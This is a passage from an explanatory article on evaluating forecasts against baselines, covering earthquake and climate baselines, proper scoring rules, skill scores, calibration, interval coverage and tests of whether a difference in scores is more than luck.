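The rule uses only the familiar fact that earthquakes cluster. It passes because the shuffled earthquakes don't cluster, and because the test keeps the alarms at their original times. If the earthquakes had come at other times, the alarms would have too. A sophisticated method could therefore pass the same test without being any better than the automatic alarm.

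This casts doubt on the evidence for some published methods but doesn't show that the methods fail. Luen and Stark discuss two algorithms whose developers reported in 1999 that the algorithms had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997. The developers calculated that the probability of such a result by chance was below 1%, but they assumed that earthquake rates were constant over time. Luen and Stark did not compare the algorithms with the automatic alarm, so their paper doesn't show whether the algorithms predict better than it does.

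A fair comparison should give both methods the same total amount of alarm, measured in space and time, and count how many earthquakes each predicts. An earlier study by Stark suggests adjusting the simple rule by tossing a weighted coin after each qualifying earthquake and raising an alarm only if it lands heads. A lower chance of heads produces fewer alarms.

ETAS is a more refined clustering baseline. In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer suggest treating it as the null model. They add that ETAS now has many versions with different settings, so the name alone does not specify a baseline.

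### Old climatology in a warming climate

A baseline can also become too weak because conditions have changed since the years it describes. For example, if the temperature at a place rises by 0.03°C a year and varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.6°C, the 1981–2000 average will be about 0.6°C too cold, on average, as a baseline for 2001–2021. Its mean squared error will be about 0.77, of which 0.41 comes from the warming. A forecaster who continued the trend would remove more than half of this error without being able to predict which years would be unusually warm or cold.

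Palma and colleagues used the same two periods, but they modelled the warming separately and also measured skill with the trend removed. They found that trends dominated the skill of their temperature forecasts. *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (2022) used artificial forecasts to show that measured skill rose with the share of the variation that came from the trend, even when the forecasts got the size of the trend wrong. It found the same effect in ECMWF's real forecasts, most strongly in the tropics. Inkstain's *Climate Change and Forecast Skill* (2008) reports that Robert Livezey and Marina Timofeyeva reviewed the first decade of official US seasonal forecasts and also traced much of their skill to long-term trends.

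The World Meteorological Organization now updates its standard 30-year averages every ten years because the climate is warming, according to WMO's *It's warmer than average. But what is average?*. Even so, the 1991–2020 average is centred on the start of 2006, so in 2026 it is about 20 years behind. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, instead removed a straight-line temperature trend from both the forecasts and the observations before scoring them. In a prospective test, it may be simpler to include the trend in the baseline, as long as the tester fits it only to earlier years.

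A forecast of a warm year can be useful whether the warmth comes from the long-term trend or from something particular to that year. In *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, Risbey, Squire and Baldissera Pacchetti (2022) treat both as real sources of skill, since climate forecasts gain accuracy from the observed starting state and from changing influences on the climate. But a straight line captures much of the warming with almost no effort, so the case for an expensive model depends on how much it improves on that line.

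### Poor tuning and late changes

Even the right kind of baseline is weak if nobody has tuned it. In the wind study, calibrated persistence clearly beat raw persistence. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) criticizes papers on neural networks for forecasting because they often leave out classical methods suited to the data. It cites a 2022 critique in which very simple linear models beat the leading transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on all nine standard datasets.

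Bad tuning can also make a baseline too strong. *State-space modeling of intra-seasonal persistence in daily climate indices* (2018) forecast winter averages from the mean of recent days, and chose the number of days that worked best for the same winters it was forecasting. It acknowledges that the accuracy of these persistence forecasts is probably overestimated. An elaborate model might lose to such a baseline only because the baseline was tuned on the test data.

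The protocol must therefore specify the baseline's settings as well as its name. For climatology, it should state which years to use and how wide a window to take around the target date. For persistence, it should give the averaging period, the amount of damping and the method for setting the spread. The El Niño regression leaves more room for adjustment, and Lloyd Hughes (2004) tested how changes to its structure affected its skill. The baseline should also receive new data as often as the model does. If the modellers refit the model every month but leave the baseline's parameters unchanged, some of the model's advantage may come only from newer data.

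In the COVID-19 study of Germany and Poland, the researchers registered only one baseline in advance, the last observed value. They added trend extrapolation and exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent values more weight) later, after recognising that they needed comparisons that were simple "but not completely naive". They disclosed this, and the extra comparisons are informative. But researchers who can add baselines during a study could keep only the ones that make the models look good, so the registered comparison is better evidence.

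### When the baseline contains expertise

The stronger a baseline is, the less it resembles the uninformed guess that "no skill" suggests. ETAS is the product of decades of research on aftershocks. Even damped persistence is used in professional forecasting. Barnston (2010) describes seasonal climate forecasts that used it for sea temperatures outside the tropics, shrinking departures from normal to about 37% of their size every three months. A new model that only matches such a baseline has matched a method that experts chose to use, so a tie does not show that the model is useless.

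Someone who already has the baseline needs to know whether adding the model improves the forecast. It can, even if the model is less accurate than the baseline. Suppose neither forecast has systematic bias, the baseline's errors have a variance of 1.0, the model's errors have a variance of 1.2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The plain average of the two forecasts then has an error variance of (1.0 + 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 × √1.2)/4, or about 0.82, which is 18% lower than the baseline's. If the correlation is 0.9, the average has an error variance of about 1.04, which is worse than the baseline alone.

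These figures are consistent with a theoretical result, cited by Metzger (2004), that the best combination of independent weather forecasts reduces error variance by about 20%. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) analysed the correlations among COVID-19 models and recommends considering independence when building combined forecasts. A combination is a new forecast, so the tester has to fix its weights in advance and compare it with the baseline alone. Weights chosen after the outcomes are known would make almost any model seem to contribute.

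A model may also help people make decisions for which the baseline offers no guidance. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, which examined Ebola forecasts in Sierra Leone in 2014–15, argues that the quality of the recommended decisions should be the guiding principle whenever possible. Its model represented infection and recovery, so health officials could use such a model to estimate the effect of a vaccine. They could not get that estimate from a baseline that predicts the same number of cases as last week. A poor record of forecasting cases would be a reason to doubt the vaccine estimate, but a good record would not prove it right.

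Average accuracy can also hide differences on the most important events. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer note that most versions of ETAS forecast aftershocks well but do little better than a constant-rate model on the largest earthquakes, which matter most for building codes and public safety. They suggest giving more weight to earthquakes that release more energy or could do more damage. A model that tied with ETAS overall but did better on large earthquakes would be an advance. Developers who expect such an advantage should state it in the protocol, because almost any losing model will look good on some subset of events chosen afterwards.

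## Scoring forecasts, computing skill and checking calibration

Once a protocol fixes the forecast and the baseline, the tester needs a rule that turns probabilities and outcomes into a number. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of a flood in a district on 100 occasions. The forecaster says 20% on 50 of them, and 10 floods follow. The forecaster says 60% on the other 50, and 20 floods follow. Floods occur on 30 of the 100 occasions, so a simple baseline is a constant forecast of 30%.

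The forecaster had some ability to tell when floods were more likely, because floods were twice as frequent after the higher probability as after the lower one. But floods followed the 60% forecasts only 40% of the time, so those forecasts were far too high. Only some scores reflect both facts.

### From hit rates to proper scores

Finley's measure of success, the share of correct forecasts, is also called the hit rate. A probability forecast counts as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. Here 20% counts as "no" and 60% as "yes", so the forecaster was right 40 + 20 = 60 times. The constant 30% always counts as "no" and was right 70 times. If the forecaster recalibrates by replacing 60% with 40%, the observed frequency, all the forecasts count as "no". The hit rate is then 70%, the same as the baseline's, even though the recalibrated forecasts still separate the riskier occasions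 from the safer ones.

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that the hit rate is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance gets the same expected hit rate by stating 99%.

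The average gap between probability and outcome, with outcomes coded 0 or 1, uses the whole probability but is worse. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and states *p* expects a gap of 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is smallest when *p* = 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that forecasters improve their expected score by moving every forecast to 0 or 1, except when the believed chance is exactly 50%. The table includes a forecaster who does this.

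| Forecast | Hit rate | Average gap | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60%, as issued | 60% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.627 |
| Constant 30% (baseline) | 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 20% and 40%, recalibrated | 70% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.587 |
| Always 0% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Lower is better in every column except the hit rate. Always forecasting 0% gives the lowest average gap, even though it means calling floods impossible in a place that had 30 of them.

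### Four proper scores

For *N* forecasts with probabilities *pᵢ* and outcomes *yᵢ*, the Brier score is

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

In the example, the 20% forecasts contribute 10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2² = 8, and the 60% forecasts contribute 20 × 0.4² + 30 × 0.6² = 14. Dividing the total of 22 by the 100 forecasts gives a score of 0.22. Gneiting and Raftery's version adds the squared errors for "event" and "no event", which doubles every value, so readers should check which version a source uses before comparing scores.

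It takes only a few lines to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. The forecaster expects a penalty of (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. The expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*, so any dishonest forecast makes the expected score worse. For example, stating 60% when the chance is 40% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected score for each forecast.

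The log score is −ln(probability given to what happened). A forecast of 60% scores 0.51 if the flood comes and 0.92 if it doesn't. The expected score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is zero only at *p* = *q*, so this score is strictly proper too. Gneiting and Raftery leave out the minus sign, so higher scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that lower scores are better in most recent work.

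Some outcomes fall into ordered categories, such as the five temperature ranges in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σ (*Pₖ* − *Oₖ*)²,

where *Pₖ* is the forecast probability of category *k* or lower, and *Oₖ* is 1 if the outcome was in category *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hottest range occurs. One forecaster had put 60% on the second-hottest range and 10% on each of the others, while another had put 60% on the coldest and 10% on each of the others. Both gave the outcome a 10% chance, so their log scores are equal, and so are their Brier scores. Their ranked probability scores are 0.95 and 2.30, because the first forecaster was nearly right. This only makes sense when categories have an order. For the phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical weather, ECMWF uses a Brier score because the phases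 don't form a ranking.

For a continuous quantity, the forecaster states a full distribution, with *F*(*z*) the probability of a value of *z* or less. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z*)]² d*z*,

where *H*(*z*) is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. It therefore adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will the value be *z* or less?" across all *z*. An equivalent form is easier to use with simulations:

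CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *y* is the outcome and *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. If a model's three equally likely simulations give a river level of 2, 4 and 6 metres and the level turns out to be 5, the average distance from the outcome is 1.67 and the average distance between draws is 1.78. The score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 metres. For a single-valued forecast the second term vanishes and the score is simply the absolute error, so testers can compare a distribution directly with a "no change" forecast.

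### Skill and information gain

The skill score is 1 − *S*/*S*_baseline, where *S* and *S*_baseline are the average scores of the forecast and the baseline. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative value means that the baseline was better. With the Brier score, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.22/0.21, or −0.05, before recalibration and 1 − 0.20/0.21, or +0.05, afterward. The formula works only for scores that are zero for a perfect forecast.

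The baseline in this example has an unfair advantage, because nobody knew in advance that floods would occur on 30% of occasions. By the formula for *B*, a constant forecast of *c* would have scored 0.21 + (*c* − 0.3)². If the historical records had suggested 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.22 and tied with the forecaster. Using the base rate of the test itself also makes the skill score slightly improper, even though the Brier score is proper. The denominator then depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster can improve their expected skill score by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by Murphy that this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that it doesn't arise if the base rate comes from other data.

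Jolliffe and Stephenson also warn that different forecasts without skill can get different scores. Randomly shuffling the forecaster's 20% and 60% forecasts across the occasions would give an expected Brier score of about 0.26. The forecaster's score is better than this but worse than the constant forecast's. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best score possible without skill, which here is the constant forecast's score.

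Averaging skill scores from different periods can mislead. Suppose the baseline's error is 0.10 in a calm week and 0.40 in a stormy one, while a model's is 0.15 and 0.30. The model's skill is −0.50 in the first week and +0.25 in the second, an average of −0.125. But its total error over both weeks is 0.45 against the baseline's 0.50, which gives a skill of +0.10. The calm week dominates the average because skill is calculated by dividing by the baseline's error, which was small that week. For this reason, ECMWF adds up the scores for a competition period before taking the ratio.

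With log scores, testers usually report a difference instead of a ratio. The information gain per event is

IG = (total log score of the baseline − total log score of the forecast) / number of events.

In the flood example, the totals are 61.1 for the baseline, 62.7 for the original forecasts and 58.7 after recalibration. With 30 floods, the information gain is −0.05 per flood before recalibration and +0.08 after it. These figures are in nats because they use natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.

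Earthquake forecasters often state an expected number *x* of earthquakes instead of a probability. If *y* earthquakes occur, the Poisson score is *x* − *y* ln *x*. In *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) applied this score to weekly forecasts for 8,993 small areas of Italy between 2005 and 2020. One version of ETAS gained 0.925 nats per earthquake over a model based on short-term probabilities. If two models expect the same total number of earthquakes, this gain means the better one typically forecast 2.5 times the rate where earthquakes occurred. Brehmer and colleagues proved that, despite its name, the Poisson score remains valid when earthquakes cluster, as long as the forecasts are expected numbers. Their weekly forecasts start every day and overlap, so each earthquake counts about seven times, and the 1,834 earthquakes used to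 calculate the gain per earthquake correspond to about 260 distinct ones.

### Calibration and Murphy's split

To find out why a forecaster with a skill score of −0.05 did worse than the baseline, the tester checks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities were too high. The flood forecaster has one point on the diagonal, at (20%, 20%), and one well below it, at (60%, 40%).

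Even a calibrated forecaster's points will scatter around the diagonal. With 50 independent forecasts of 60%, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Brehmer and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal to show how much scatter to expect.

Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose the forecaster uses *K* different probabilities, stating *Pₖ* on *nₖ* occasions, and the event follows with frequency *fₖ*. If *f* is the overall frequency, then

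- reliability = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*fₖ* − *Pₖ*)²
- resolution = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*fₖ* − *f*)²
- uncertainty = *f*(1 − *f*)

and *B* = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Despite its name, the reliability term measures unreliability, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separated risky occasions from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of the constant baseline.

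For the floods, reliability is 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, resolution is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01, and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Telling the occasions apart improved the forecaster's score by 0.01, but overconfidence about the dangerous ones worsened it by 0.02. The skill score is (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty, so a forecast beats the base rate of its own sample only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

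Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the three terms are differences between scores. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score (0.22 − 0.20), and resolution is the baseline's score minus the recalibrated score (0.21 − 0.20). The same subtraction works for any score, and Siegert applied it with the CRPS to 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts. The forecasts had an average score of 0.138°C, and recalibration improved it by less than 0.002°C, so they were already well calibrated. Their skill was 36% against climatology and 23% against a baseline that used the previous summer's temperature. Siegert fitted the corrections and baselines to the same 27 years, so these figures illustrate the method but don't establish how well the forecasts would do on new summers.

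Miscalibration is usually easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can always improve calibration but can't create resolution. Brehmer and colleagues multiplied all of one earthquake model's forecasts by four, which made its calibration much worse but didn't change its ability to distinguish dangerous times and places. A negative skill score can therefore come from a model worth recalibrating or from one with no useful resolution, and only splitting the score into calibration and resolution shows which.

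But the recalibrated score of 0.20 is too favorable, because the correction from 60% to 40% was scored on the same outcomes used to make it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that calculations like this overstate what recalibration could achieve. If the true chances are exactly 20% and 40%, someone who estimated each from 50 past cases would score about 0.204 on new cases. A baseline estimated from the same 100 cases would score 0.212, so the expected skill falls from 0.048 to about 0.038.

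The optimism is much greater when there are many different probabilities. If all 100 forecasts had been different, each "frequency" would be 0 or 1, and recalibration would produce a perfect score from hindsight alone. To avoid this, testers usually group similar probabilities into bins, although the choice of bins affects the result. Brehmer and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the groups, requiring only that higher forecasts never get lower corrected values.

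### Sharpness and distributions

The constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated on these 100 occasions, but it doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. To guard against such forecasts, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A forecast is sharp if it concentrates its probability on a narrow range. Unlike calibration, sharpness does not depend on the outcomes.

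To check a full distribution, the tester computes *F*(*y*), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT. If a forecaster gave a river a 90% chance of staying at or below the level it then reached, the PIT value is 0.9. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

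| Shape of PIT histogram | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| Flat | Consistent with good calibration |
| U-shaped | Forecast distributions too narrow; too many outcomes in the tails |
| Humped in the middle | Forecast distributions too wide |
| Sloping to one side | Forecasts consistently too high or too low |

A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and random noise. An ideal forecaster knew the signal, and a climatological forecaster gave the same long-run distribution every time. Both had flat histograms, and their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, respectively. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were 41% wider, and its average CRPS was 0.78, against 0.56 for the ideal forecaster. Another simulated forecaster switched at random between distributions that were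 too high, too low and too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the histogram still looked flat because the errors cancelled out.

Gneiting and colleagues compared 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. The baseline was persistence, with a spread taken from its 19 most recent errors. It was already well calibrated, as its 90% intervals contained 89.2% of outcomes, compared with 88.4% for an elaborate model that used weather regimes and data from nearby sites. The elaborate model did better because its forecasts were sharper. Its intervals were much narrower, averaging 5.3 metres per second against 7.5, and its CRPS was 19% lower.

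### How often intervals contain the outcome

Many forecasters give only an interval, such as a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer. The tester can then count how often these intervals contain the answer. People tend to make them too narrow, and some forecasts about AI are clear examples.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and requested 90% intervals for the answers. One question was what share of human participants the best available AI system would outscore in a recognised programming contest. When Carlini (2025) reviewed the responses the following February, it was too early to grade them, but the intervals for this question were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the correct answer, whatever it turned out to be. Readers could have guaranteed a correct interval by entering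 0 to 100%.

This evidence is unusual because it shows overconfidence without using any outcomes. If every reader's interval had deserved 90% confidence, the expected share of correct intervals would have been 90%, which is impossible if at most 50% can be correct. This doesn't show which readers were overconfident, and some may have given sensible ranges. Carlini found the same tendency across all the questions. For the value of the leading AI companies, some readers were 90% confident in a range of $300 billion to $500 billion, while one chose $2 billion to $20 trillion.

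*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* reports a similar result for the forecasting platform Metaculus, based on 16 numerical questions relevant to the speed or safety of AI progress. Only 2 of the answers fell within the platform's middle 50% interval, when about 8 should have, so the intervals were too narrow. Eight questions resolved toward faster or less safe progress than predicted and eight toward slower or safer progress, so the errors had no consistent direction. Sixteen questions about the same field are a small sample, and their errors may be related.

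Models can be overconfident too. *Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) compared a neural forecaster called DeepNPTS with intervals that need no training. The simplest is persistence with a spread taken from past changes, much like the influenza hubs' baseline. With 99 past changes, its 95% interval extends above and below the latest value by the size of the 95th smallest change. This is a basic form of conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from a method's own past errors. A seasonal version uses seasonal persistence instead, and a combined version uses whichever of the two had smaller past errors when forecasting that far ahead.

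Manokhin tested them on the six datasets from the paper that introduced DeepNPTS, including electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. The forecasts extended up to 24 hours or 30 days ahead, and all the intervals were supposed to contain the outcome 95% of the time.

| Method | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Average CRPS rank among eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 4.46 |
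| Combined simple interval | 84% | 4.61 |
| Seasonal simple interval | 85% | 4.74 |
| Latest-value simple interval | 76% | 5.74 |

DeepNPTS missed 34% of outcomes, more than twice as many as the seasonal and combined intervals. A 95% interval should miss only 5%, so none of the four sets of intervals was well calibrated. DeepNPTS ranked slightly ahead of the other three on CRPS, which reflects accuracy and sharpness as well as calibration. The neural forecasts were therefore badly overconfident, but this doesn't show that the simple ones were better overall. The result also applies to only one configuration of DeepNPTS, which Manokhin did not re-tune. The best CRPS rank, 3.49, went to another seasonal method, which Manokhin had published earlier.

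The latest-value interval did poorly because its width stays the same however far ahead the forecast is. On the hourly datasets its coverage fell from 99% at one hour to as low as 64% later in the day. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how to fix this by calculating a separate width from past errors at each distance ahead.

The latest-value interval did much better one step ahead. Across 2,217 series it contained 91% of outcomes, at least as many as any of the 19 methods Manokhin compared it with. Several methods that adapt to changing conditions still beat it on the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the interval missed, where α is the intended miss rate, so for a 95% interval it is 40 times that distance. The adaptive methods covered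 slightly fewer outcomes, but their intervals were narrow enough to give them better scores overall. Coverage alone would have ranked them lower because it does not penalise wide intervals.

### What the choice of score changes

Under any strictly proper score, forecasting the true probabilities gives the best result on average. Two such scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that more data won't necessarily remove the difference. In the Italian earthquake study, one version of ETAS ranked first among five models on squared error, while a weighted combination of models ranked first on the Poisson score. The difference on the Poisson score was small enough to be due to chance.

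Each score emphasises different decisions. Suppose protecting the district from a flood costs a fraction *c* of the damage the flood would do, so that protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds *c*. If *c* is 0.3, officials who follow the flood forecaster protect the district on 50 occasions, which costs as much as the damage from 15 floods. They also suffer 10 unprotected floods, so their total cost equals the damage from 25 floods. Officials who rely on the baseline have a total cost of 30, whether they always protect or never do. If *c* is 0.5, following the forecaster costs 35 and following the baseline still costs 30.

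The forecaster's advice is better than the baseline for any *c* between 0.2 and 0.4, worse between 0.4 and 0.6, and equivalent elsewhere. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score weights all values of *c* equally. With equal weights, the harm here outweighs the benefit, so the skill is negative. Officials with cheaper protection (*c* between 0.2 and 0.4) would still have been right to prefer this forecaster. The log score gives more weight to values of *c* near 0 and 1. The Poisson score also emphasises low thresholds. Brehmer and colleagues consider it more relevant to earthquakes than squared error because people must decide on precautions when the expected number of damaging earthquakes is very small.

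The Brier and log scores differ most clearly at very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster states that figure while another states 1 in a million. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse, which is too small a difference to detect in almost any test, but the expected log score is 75% worse. Understating the risk of a rare disaster a thousandfold is a serious error, and a tester who uses only the Brier score would probably miss it.

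The log score has the opposite drawback. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the penalty is infinite, and the average stays infinite however good the other forecasts are. This may be fair if the forecaster really judged the event impossible, but a zero can also come from rounding or from a simulation that happened not to produce the event. A protocol can prevent infinite penalties by setting a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.1%, the worst penalty is 6.9. Like the rest of the protocol, the minimum must be fixed in advance.

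Average scores also depend on how hard the cases are. A forecaster who knows the exact chances has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance and 0.25 on events with a 50% chance. Gneiting and Raftery therefore caution that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. In a dispute over its AI forecasts, Metaculus rejected the claim that a Brier score of 0.207 was "near chance". The score is 17% better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%, but always stating 29% would also have scored about 0.207 if 29% of the questions had resolved "yes". Metaculus reported that its forecasts beat simple baselines on its larger set of questions, which is the more informative comparison.

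A skill score doesn't remove the problem if the baseline ignores known differences between cases. If floods follow 5% of forecasts in one district and 50% in another, with equal numbers of forecasts for each, a forecaster who always gives the local long-run rate will have an average Brier score of 0.149. A baseline that uses the overall rate of 27.5% for both districts will score 0.199, so the forecaster will appear to have a skill of 25% just for repeating the local climatology. The tester can prevent this by calculating a separate baseline for each district, which reduces the skill to zero.

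## Deciding whether a difference is more than luck

After recalibration, the flood forecaster of the previous section had a skill of 5% over 100 occasions. To check whether luck could explain this lead, the tester subtracts the forecast's score from the baseline's on each occasion. With the Brier score, if the forecast is 40% and the baseline is 30%, a flood gives a difference of 0.7² − 0.6² = 0.13 in the forecaster's favour, and a dry outcome gives 0.3² − 0.4² = −0.07. The 100 differences have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.089. If the occasions are independent, the standard error of the mean is 0.089/√100, or about 0.009, and the 95% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.028, so luck could easily account for the lead. If the true advantage is 0.010, the tester needs about 630 occasions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

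Pairing the scores removes the variation caused by some cases being harder than others. If the tester treated the two sets of flood scores as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 0.026, nearly three times as large. Pairing also greatly reduces the standard error for questions about world events. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in AI systems' scores to question difficulty.

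### Outcomes that cluster

Successive differences are often correlated, which makes the simple standard error too small. The Diebold–Mariano test, published by two econometricians in 1995, allows for this. Its statistic is

*z* = √*n* × *d̄*/*σ̂*, with *σ̂*² = *γ*₀ + 2(*γ*₁ + … + *γ*_L),

where *d̄* is the mean difference, *γ*₀ is the variance of the differences and *γₗ* is the covariance between differences *l* steps apart. The sum stops at a lag *L* beyond which the differences are roughly uncorrelated. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

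Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, applied the test to the Italian earthquake models. They first added up each model's scores over all 8,993 areas, so that each day gave one difference and neighbouring areas didn't count as separate evidence. Because weekly forecasts issued up to six days apart overlap, they set *L* to 6. If overlap were the only source of correlation, the correct variance would be about seven times the naive one. Over 15 years, one version of ETAS outscored another by 0.25 nats per earthquake, but *z* was only 1.56. They recommend that this test replace the paired test CSEP had been using, which estimates the variance incorrectly.

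The correction can fail in short records. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is often negative when forecasts look several steps ahead, which leaves no usable test statistic.

A block bootstrap avoids the formula. The tester cuts the record of paired differences into blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement until the artificial record is as long as the real one, and computes its mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means gives an interval. The blocks, like the 30-day blocks in the earthquake protocol, must be long enough to keep related outcomes together, such as those in all the districts hit by one storm. If the record contains only five storms, it has only five blocks, and more resampling can't make up for having so few.

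### How much evidence a rare hazard needs

Suppose a hazard has a true annual chance of 4% at each site. A model correctly says 4%, while the baseline says 2%. In a year with the event, the model's log score is better by ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693 nats. In a year without it, the model's score is worse by ln(0.98/0.96), or 0.021. The expected gain is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.008 nats a year,

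and the standard deviation is (0.693 + 0.021) × √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 0.14. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.140/0.0079)² ≈ 2,400

independent site-years, a site-year being one site observed for one year. The baseline is wrong by a factor of two, and it would still take 2,400 years to establish this at a single site. After 50 years, the baseline would have the better score with a probability of 40%.

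Those 2,400 site-years contain about 98 events on average. If the chances were ten times smaller, 0.4% and 0.2%, the test would need about 25,000 site-years but still only about 101 events, so whether a test has enough data depends mainly on the number of events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme values. As the extremes become rarer, the test needs more observations but not more extremes.

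With very few events, the usual test not only lacks power but can also favour the wrong forecast. There is a 13% chance that 50 site-years contain no event. Every difference then favours the baseline by the same 0.021, so the standard error is zero and anyone applying the formula mechanically will conclude, with apparent certainty, that the wrong forecast is better. Coelho simulated pairs of interval forecasts that were equally good overall, one with narrower intervals than the other. With 250 observations and a 1% target miss rate, the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the narrower intervals in 12% of samples instead of the correct 2.5%. The rate was above 5% in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses. Two standard small-sample corrections barely helped. A bootstrap that recalculates the whole test statistic in each resample kept the rate at or below 3.6% in all but one case, which had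 only four expected misses.

The same bias appears in real forecasts. Coelho compared models of extreme losses on seven stock indices over 250-day windows. Among the significant results, 18.4% of those favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one.

### Finding more events

Pooling regions is one way to collect 2,400 site-years. A hundred sites would supply them in 24 years if the sites were independent and the model had the same advantage everywhere, but neither assumption is safe. If the score differences at any two sites in the same year have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the yearly average is about six times (1 + 99 × 0.05) what it would be if the sites were independent, and the test takes about 145 years. Pooling can also hide the fact that a model is excellent in one region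 and poor in another.

Lowering the threshold for what counts as an event gives a test more statistical power. If the true chance of a smaller flood is 40% and the baseline gives 20%, about 165 site-years are enough to show that the difference is more than luck. Seismologists routinely lower the threshold, since the California test had only a handful of larger earthquakes. The tester must then assume that a model that forecasts small events better also forecasts destructive ones better. This assumption is doubtful for the earthquake model ETAS, whose advantage is mainly in forecasting aftershocks.

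The tester can also score precursors, such as extreme rainfall upstream of a town. Rainfall forecasts can be tested every season, but they are relevant to floods only if the link between rain and flooding is known and stays the same. A new dam, for example, would change that link. Whichever remedy the tester chooses, the result applies directly only to the events that were scored, and applying it to disasters requires separate evidence.

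### Judging only the disasters

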